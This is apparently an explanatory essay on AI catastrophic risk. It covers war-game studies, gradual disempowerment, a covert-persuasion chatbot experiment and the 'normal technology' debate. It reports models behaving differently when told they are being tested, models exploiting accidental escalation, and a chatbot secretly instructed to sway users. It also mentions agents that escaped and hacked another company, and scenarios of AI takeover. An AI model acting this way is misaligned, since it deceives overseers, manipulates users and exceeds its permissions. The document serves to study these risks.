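Armed forces already use language models for some staff work, so researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises. In an influential early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated somewhat at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally made a sudden violent or nuclear move. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old.

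In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would do, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three of the higher levels, as a share of the games it played (a game against itself counts twice).

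| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one case, chosen deliberately) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two cases, both after simulated accidents) |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones are aimed at the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. When one side made a nuclear threat or went further, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

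Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious to anyone who tested it only without a deadline.

The games also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited", and an accident turned it into all-out war. In other games, a model that had escalated by accident reasoned that its opponent would think the move was deliberate, and tried to benefit from that. A human government might be tempted to do the same, but it might also tell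 its opponent that the escalation was an accident.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far lower rates of nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models about 151 situations, varying the country and the wording, and repeated every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

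Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would give about a 27 per cent chance over 16 turns. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, and every game ended with a winner. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no response from the other side.

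The clearest objection to all these studies is that their games differ from a real chain of command. No government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons. A real president has advisers, allies and generals who can object, and children who live in the country under threat. Payne's figure of 86 per cent is therefore not a forecast. It also lacks a human comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

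The studies are more useful for judging models in a limited role, where an officer asks one to suggest options. In this role, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Two officers who asked the same question could get very different advice, each unaware that another run might have produced a different answer.

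Models may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. When the question began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score went down, and the average fell to about 7. The chance of winning had the most influence on 17 models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 with it. A safety test that tells models they are being tested could therefore make them look more peaceful than they would be in use, though this doesn't prove that the models were being deceptive.

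Nobody knows exactly why models escalate conflicts in war games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute and calls for research into the cause. It could lie in the models or in the way researchers write the games. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that a language model sometimes also acts as the referee, so it determines both what a country tries to do and whether it works. Matlin thinks such games are good for exposing a model's faults, but that armed forces should not base plans on them without a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that use.

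### Who decides to fire?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Some have existed for decades, mostly for defence. For example, the Phalanx guns on American warships are designed to shoot down incoming missiles by themselves because a sailor would react too slowly. Cheap drones that can find their own targets make the issue much larger, since an army can launch thousands of them.

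On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

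The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work, as DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). If the Pentagon meets that target, the command will begin work more than a year before the deadline for the experts in Geneva to finish.

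Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use them. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this together in November 2024. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) takes the same position, although the company also argues for wider use of AI in national security. These promises are valuable but hard to verify, and they mainly cover the final decision, so a president who personally ordered a launch after reading a mistaken AI-written summary would still have kept the promise.

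### What could halt a military crisis?

Exchanges can halt a market because traders rely on the exchanges' computers to trade. After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the SEC and the exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast. Separate market-wide halts stopped American share trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time. Exchanges can also cancel trades after the fact. They cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, but let most of Knight Capital's mistaken trades in 2012 stand.

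Trading halts can make a fall worse if traders expect them. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before the limit, and the markets closed early twice in four days. The government then dropped the rule.

Hostile states have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt trading, and nobody can cancel a missile strike. The closest thing to a trading halt is an arrangement that gives leaders more time. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can still retaliate after a first strike, and its leaders don't need to act on an unconfirmed warning. A second type of sensor can contradict the first, as Soviet radar did in 1983. Leaders can also talk to each other, but this was slow during the Cuban missile crisis, when one long message from Moscow took about 12 hours to reach Washington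 and be decoded. The two governments set up a direct line the following year.

These arrangements work best when a crisis unfolds over minutes or hours. They would do little to stop a first exchange of fire between two groups of autonomous drones at a border, because it might be over before either government knew about it. Whether the fighting went further would then depend on whether each government believed the other's explanation.

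On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan did not fire back, and India publicly admitted the mistake two days later. Pakistan's commanders had tracked a single missile and had time to see where it landed. They might not have had that time if an automated system had been set to respond.

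## Can many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

Many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe if they wore a society down faster than it recovered, until it collapsed under a shock it would once have survived. Researchers call this accumulative risk. Good evidence supports some steps in the argument, but the last one, from a weakened society to a collapse with no recovery, is still mostly speculation.

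In the story of the certificates, one fault caused nearly all the damage in one night. Suppose that over the previous ten years, hospitals had stopped keeping paper records, grid operators had let their most experienced engineers go, and people had learned to distrust official messages. None of those changes would have been a disaster by itself, but together they might determine whether the country got through the week.

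### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates a "decisive" route to existential catastrophe from an "accumulative" one. The decisive route is the usual story of takeover:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence whose goal conflicts with human survival. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.
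2. The system acquires computers, energy and factories, because these help with almost any goal.
3. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing around the system holds it back.
4. Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

The accumulative route needs no superintelligence:

1. Many different AI systems do limited harm in different places, for example by spreading false news or putting people out of work.
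2. The harm spreads along particular links, such as from job losses to politics, and doesn't reach everything at once.
3. Harms from different sources aggravate one another, and institutions get worse at correcting them.
4. Once institutions are weak enough, a shock sets off failures from which society never recovers.

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of small AI harms to climate change, in which each emission is minor. She draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. A system under slowly growing strain can look stable for a long time and then change abruptly.

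She illustrates this with an invented world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and fake videos and messages have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

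This scenario illustrates the argument poorly, because a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. Much of the harm also comes from misuse, since the final shock is a deliberate attack. To show that the earlier damage mattered, the scenario would need a second world that suffered the same attack without the preceding decades of decline, and recovered.

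### How harms make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, looks more closely at how the harms would interact. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes four ways in which harm from AI could weaken a society's general ability to deal with trouble:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
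- Work on one problem could use up the money, staff and attention that other problems need.
- Rich people could buy protection from the damage, for example in private hospitals, and so have less reason to do anything about it.
- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

When staff are limited, two harms together can be worse than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a country's repair teams can deal with 10 serious computer failures a week, and cyberattacks and AI accidents each cause 6. The teams could cope with either alone, but with both the backlog grows by 2 a week and reaches 104 after a year. Something like this happened in Britain during the Covid pandemic, which at its peaks left hospitals with little capacity for other patients.

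Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand most decisions to competing AI systems that serve narrow interests. Or AI systems could seize power themselves, which would be easier in a society already in disarray. All three concern who holds power. Bales addresses a sudden collapse like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario only in a footnote, noting that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

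Bales claims only that this danger is plausible enough to deserve further study, much as NASA's engineers examine ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. Bales deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better defence against cyberattacks, and interactions that would reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident leading to stricter rules. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't show what the overall effect would be.

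In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) extends Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective, with particular attention to feedback loops. He sorts structural risks into those that begin with existing pressures (a company releases an untested model because its rivals are close behind), those that begin with the technology (recommendation algorithms push users towards extreme views), and loops in which the pressures and the technology reinforce each other. Trust, power and incentives drive all three. In one example, distrust between China and the United States led to American restrictions on advanced chips, which created a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own chips.

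Kilian admits that deciding which category a risk belongs in is often a chicken-and-egg question, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* had already warned that a separate category of structural risk would have vague boundaries. A bigger gap is that Kilian's diagram of the loops doesn't show how strong they are, so a loop that fades out would look the same as one that keeps growing. Suppose one country spends an extra $1 billion on military AI, its rival responds with another $0.5 billion, and each later response is also half the last increase. The total increase is then $2 billion. If each response is nine-tenths of the last increase, the total is $10 billion. If each response at least matches the last increase, spending grows until something else stops it.

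### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might involve no sudden shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems could do all the work, people could still vote and boycott companies, but governments and companies would have much less reason to respond.

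In the United States, labour income has made up about 60 per cent of the economy for more than a century. People spend most of that income, and so influence what companies produce. If companies replace workers with AI, that influence shrinks. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Culture might change in a similar way, because a harmful ideology has so far needed living people to spread it, and AI systems could spread one without them.

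The best evidence for the political part comes from states that live on oil revenue, which often answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception, as one of the world's strongest democracies. But it was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, so perhaps good institutions can survive after a state stops depending on its citizens, even if that dependence helped create them.

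Kulveit and colleagues expect people to find the process hard to stop even if they notice it, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they then depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but have little influence. This follows fairly directly from the argument if AI replaces nearly all human work. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live, and humanity may die out. For that to happen, governments would also have to let their own citizens starve in a very rich world. People's loss of bargaining power makes this possible, but doesn't by itself make it likely.

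### Is gradual disempowerment a takeover?

Gradual disempowerment isn't a takeover if that means AI systems gaining lasting power by pursuing their own goals. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with takeover because every system in it might do exactly what its owner asks. Bales also treats the two separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk under "gradual loss of control", which it classes as unintentional and caused by many systems.

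People who define takeover by its result would count even an unplanned loss of control as a takeover. If AI systems run the economy, the government and the army, and people can't get control back, it may make little difference to those people whether any system was pursuing that outcome. Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had earlier pointed out that "structural" risk can still involve AI that is out of control.

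The distinction between a takeover and gradual disempowerment matters most for prevention. Developers might stop a takeover by finding a model's hidden goals, but gradual disempowerment may not involve any. It could also lead to a takeover, because, as Bales notes, systems that already made most of a society's decisions would need little extra effort to take over the rest.

### Why wouldn't societies recover between shocks?

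Whether harms add up depends on how much a society recovers before the next one. As an invented example, suppose a society's capacity to cope starts at 100 points and each ordinary shock removes 10. Before the next shock, the society regains a fixed share of everything it has lost. A rare, severe shock removes 60 points, and the society collapses if it has fewer than 60 left.

| Share of lost capacity regained between shocks | Level at which capacity settles before each shock | Capacity left after the rare shock |
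|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 30 |
| 25% | 70 | 10 |
| 15% | 43 | None (collapse) |

In the bottom row, eight ordinary shocks are enough to make the rare one fatal. Even there, the damage levels off unless each shock also slows recovery from the next, which the interactions Bales describes would cause. If people learn from each shock, recovery speeds up and the danger shrinks. Kilian hopes for institutions that learn in this way and calls them "antifragile", a word borrowed from Nassim Taleb.

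Some societies have learned this way. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, and another in 1991 killed about 140,000. The country built shelters and improved its warnings, and in 2007 a storm of comparable strength killed about 3,400 by the official count.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave such responses out, treating society as passive and modelling only the feedback that makes things worse. People have fought back before: English textile workers smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Countries also differ, so Europe, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb job losses that would cause turmoil in the United States.

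The criticism is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's graph of growing risk includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, because it includes possible serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost their livelihoods to it. That conflict could begin before AI is anywhere near as powerful as either side expects.

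People adapt best when they can see the harm and agree on its cause, as with a cyclone, but a slow loss of influence may look like progress. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. A government that judged the effects of automation by wages would see nothing wrong until very late.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and gives Covid as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid does show that a crisis can spread quickly, but it did not cause a collapse. The world economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its earlier size in 2021. Close connections also sped up the response. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the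 first vaccines were in use before the end of the year.

### Would anyone see the threshold coming?

Nobody has worked out where the threshold lies. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating it to later research and describes early warning signals as an open question. Kulveit and colleagues also list tipping points among the questions they can't answer. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how complex laws have become. Those figures would show which way a society was moving, but not how far it was from the threshold.

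Ecologists have had some success with a different signal, which is that a system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to an American lake and found warning signs more than a year before its food web had fully changed. A government could similarly record how long hospitals and banks take to recover from each outage. But Carpenter's team could compare the lake with a second, undisturbed one, which isn't possible for the world economy.

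Without a threshold, the hypothesis is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can describe any quiet period, however long, as hidden decline. Perrow's theory of normal accidents has the same weakness. The individual steps in the hypothesis are easier to test, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Step in the argument | Best evidence so far | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| One crisis uses up the capacity to handle another | British hospitals during Covid | Strong |
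| Governments listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need | States that live on oil revenue | Moderate, with exceptions such as Norway |
| Inequality leads to unrest and weaker states | Historical studies that Bales cites | Disputed |
| A weakened world collapses and never recovers | Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 | A thought experiment only |

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation is one of the slow harms, and each success makes people easier to influence the next time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much a chatbot could shift people's opinions without telling them it was trying to.

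The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary version's users had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

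| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Range consistent with the data | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Change on a finer scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to discuss basic income. After five weeks only a third of its users had seen it mention the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics for conversation. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. When basic income came up, the sentences naming it typically totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

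Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain why the covert arguments had so little effect. The researchers estimate that the effect on people who did receive them was about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but changed their minds no more.

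Some users also noticed the bias. On average, people given the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than others rated the ordinary one, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This is a small example of the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios. However, during the eight weeks they used it about as much as others used the ordinary version.

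The comparison of 1 point with 21 exaggerates the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the effect immediately after the open conversation, and some of it would probably have faded. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, about 60 per cent of the effect of the chatbot's arguments remained after three weeks.

Other features of the experiment could have made the covert effect larger or smaller than it would be in everyday use. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so they would probably be harder to sway on abortion or immigration. The researchers also paid people to use the chatbot, which gave it more opportunities to persuade them. On the other hand, the chatbot's instructions were cautious, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might come across persuasive material,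 which may have made them more guarded.

The most important question for the accumulative hypothesis is whether the effect grew over time. Weekly surveys found no clear growth, but they weren't precise enough to rule out slow growth. If covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 point every eight weeks and none of the effect faded, the total would be 6.5 points after a year, but the weekly change would be only about an eighth of a point, far too small for those surveys to detect.

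The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quickly and secretly change millions of minds by adding a few lines to a chatbot's instructions. It provides much less evidence about gradual harms that nobody intends, such as people losing trust in news or the habit of checking facts. By asking a chatbot the same questions every month and comparing the answers, auditors could catch a company that slants it, but they would not discover that an honest chatbot's users had stopped reading anything else.

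## How bad could it get, and how likely is it?

An AI accident could kill millions of people if it helped to start a nuclear war or an epidemic, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is. Killing everyone by accident looks extremely hard. People who say that only a takeover could be truly catastrophic usually mean extinction, so they can consistently accept that an accident might kill a hundred million people. Others doubt that an AI accident will ever kill that many people, because firms and regulators have learned to manage dangerous technologies before.

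### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this more relaxed view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet.

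Narayanan and Kapoor separate technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws slowly change to suit them. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Electricity did little for factories' productivity until almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign whole factories around it. Most harm from AI comes from its use, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slower later stages to give people time to notice trouble and respond.

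Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the main responsibility for preventing accidents to the firms that build and use AI. It argues that customers and lawsuits often punish carelessness, and that regulation can fill the gaps. Its best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead. Cruise took more risks, and regulators revoked its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after one of the unit's cars, with its emergency brake switched off, killed a pedestrian.

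Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars, where it is easy to tell which one caused a crash, with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do and neither customers nor regulators have forced much change. A model that gives thousands of hospitals slightly worse advice would probably be more like social media.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for a careless company so large that it "might take down civilization with it", for example if its agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed the data on them. They consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and they want policy to make societies resilient to failures of any kind. They leave out military AI, so the essay gives no reason to worry less about accidental war.

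### Has adoption been slow in 2026?

AI's effect on the economy as a whole seems to have been gradual so far. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, describes 2026 as a time when most people use AI every day but live much as they did before. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) thinks the risks of AI are too unusual to treat it as a normal technology, but accepts that its effect on jobs has been gradual. American unemployment was still below 5 per cent in May.

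The evidence from safety-critical work is less clear. The FAA's new AI tool only advises air traffic controllers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. But hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a sepsis model from the software company Epic before outside researchers reported in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the model as an example of the need for caution. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

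Slow adoption also gives little protection against other people's AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. Some structural harms don't depend on adoption either. In November 2026, for example, banks had to install a flood of security fixes whether or not they used AI themselves.

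Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to this stage, been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan's view of accidents relies on firms having good reason to be careful, so the concession about precautions weakens it most. OpenAI had plenty of money, expert staff and a reputation to protect, and its agents still got out and hacked another company. But Kapoor and Narayanan think these incidents support a different part of their argument, that AI's faults will become obvious while it is still too weak to do serious damage. That has been true of the agents so far, though it is less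 likely to be true of a latent fault like the one in Microsoft's July update.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* criticises the argument that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. Even if AI is like earlier technologies, its harms could eventually become large, because slow adoption only limits how fast they grow. Cars spread over decades, with regulation and insurance, yet crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year. Most societies accept this because cars are so useful, and they may come to accept a similar toll from AI.

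The argument also depends on governments building resilience, which they have mostly not done. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the policy response on resilience as underwhelming, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, go further, arguing that societies can no longer reliably absorb the shocks that new technologies cause. Their examples include social media and junk food, but these did harm slowly and so don't show how a society would cope with a sudden failure.

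In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan adds that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example if AI starts to improve itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) had doubted that even self-improvement would be enough, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology. It also admits that if the framework is wrong, it is probably wrong altogether.

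### Is an accident always recoverable?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, gives one of the clearest statements of the view that takeover is the main danger. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people wouldn't notice and correct other kinds of failure before they threatened humanity's existence. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same comparison, although they also want action against accidents.

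Researchers at the RAND Corporation reached a compatible conclusion from the opposite direction, by trying to work out how AI could kill everyone. Their leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025):

- **Nuclear war.** Setting off all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.
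- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but something would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable. A few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases would not.

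Vermeer concludes that none of these could happen by accident. An AI system would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical equipment, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society had collapsed. A reply on LessWrong, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that a system that had already taken control could do this easily, since it would have as much time as it needed. This objection challenges Vermeer's view of takeover but doesn't affect his conclusion about accidents.

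History also offers some evidence that societies recover. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and European civilisation survived. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity, and engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning.

But some accidents do produce something that resists repair. Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to a power-seeking AI than contamination is, because they copy themselves, although they can't plan. Nobody has managed to eradicate influenza, even though it can't plan. An accident can also turn people into intelligent, armed adversaries. If a faulty system caused one country to fire missiles at another, the second country's government might refuse to believe it was an accident.

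Recovery also depends on systems that may fail together. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim discusses the possibility that some kinds of complexity make a society fragile enough to create catastrophic or even existential risk. For example, engineers need phones to coordinate the restart of a power grid, and phone masts need electricity or fuel. If the masts have fuel for three days, the engineers can finish a two-day restart before the phones fail. But a restart that would otherwise take four days might take several weeks, because the engineers would lose their phones after the third day.

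This also makes the Black Death a weaker precedent than it looks. Most medieval Europeans lived close to the fields that fed them. About half the world's people now eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser, made in factories that need gas, power and transport.

Even a recoverable collapse could be terrible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover, and points out that a society could remain diminished for centuries and still be able to recover. In that case, nobody alive at the start would see the recovery. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be permanent, but it isn't an accident.

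Because systems depend on each other, a long collapse is more plausible than Carlsmith's comparison suggests. That dependence still doesn't make extinction by accident likely, since some communities grow their own food and need little from the networks that would fail.

### Which accidents could kill millions?

Very few kinds of event could kill a million people within a few years, and to cause that many deaths AI would have to start one of them or make it worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which counts several million deaths as catastrophic, criticises most discussion of extinction from AI for not giving concrete steps from today's systems to the disaster. Much writing about AI accidents has the same problem.

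In the table, "shown" means it has happened, "argued" means there is a plausible mechanism or model but no actual case, and "imagined" means there is only a scenario.

| Route | Could it kill millions? | Could an AI accident start it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war after a false warning | Argued | Argued (computers have given false warnings, but no war followed) |
| Epidemic from a pathogen that escapes a laboratory | Shown for natural epidemics | Imagined (pathogens have escaped, but without AI) |
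| Months without electricity across a large country | Argued | Imagined (software faults have caused shorter blackouts) |
| Slightly harmful medical advice from a very widely used model | Argued | Argued |
| Huge releases of powerful greenhouse gases | Argued | Imagined (Vermeer thinks it would have to be deliberate) |

Nuclear war could kill the most people. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to cause a famine that killed more than five billion people. The figure depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, which is disputed. Researchers at Los Alamos found in 2018 that a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, would send up much less soot than earlier studies had assumed. But a large nuclear war would probably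 kill tens of millions of people even without a famine.

Epidemics are the only route in the table that has certainly killed millions. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, counting indirect ones. A human mistake may have started the influenza pandemic of 1977. The strain was almost identical to one from the 1950s, so many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By one estimate it killed 700,000 people. An AI system that ran experiments could conceivably make a dangerous virus while trying to make a useful one, but the virus would still have to get past the laboratory's physical barriers.

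The best evidence on long power cuts comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed most of the grid in September 2017 and some people had no electricity for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died in the first five months or so, out of a population of about 3.3 million. The same rate across the United States would mean, very roughly, 300,000 deaths. That could be too high, because the hurricane killed some people in ways unrelated to the power cuts. It could also be too low, because Puerto Rico received help from the mainland, and a whole country without power might have nobody to help it.

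An AI accident would have to break equipment to cause a power cut that long. Engineers can usually reverse a software fault within hours or days, but large transformers can take more than a year to replace. Software can do physical damage, as engineers showed in a 2007 test at the Idaho National Laboratory when they wrecked a diesel generator by switching its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. But that test simulated an attack, and an accident would have to do similar damage at a great many sites.

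Bad medical advice is the least dramatic of these routes and may be the easiest to miss. Suppose a billion people a year follow a model's health advice, and a fault in that advice raises each person's chance of dying by one in 1,000. An extra million people would die each year, but deaths worldwide would rise by less than 2 per cent. Something like this has happened on a smaller scale with the painkiller Vioxx. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues estimated that it caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States in the five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004.

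The same model might save far more people than it harmed, which was not true of Vioxx. Developers also replace models every few months, so a particular fault might not last long enough to kill a million people. But these frequent changes would make it harder for researchers to trace the deaths to any model.

### Why past losses are a poor guide to the worst case

AI accidents have killed few people so far, but we can learn much less from that record about the largest accidents than about ordinary ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100 AI incidents a year each cost more than $1 million. The table shows how often larger incidents would happen under two patterns.

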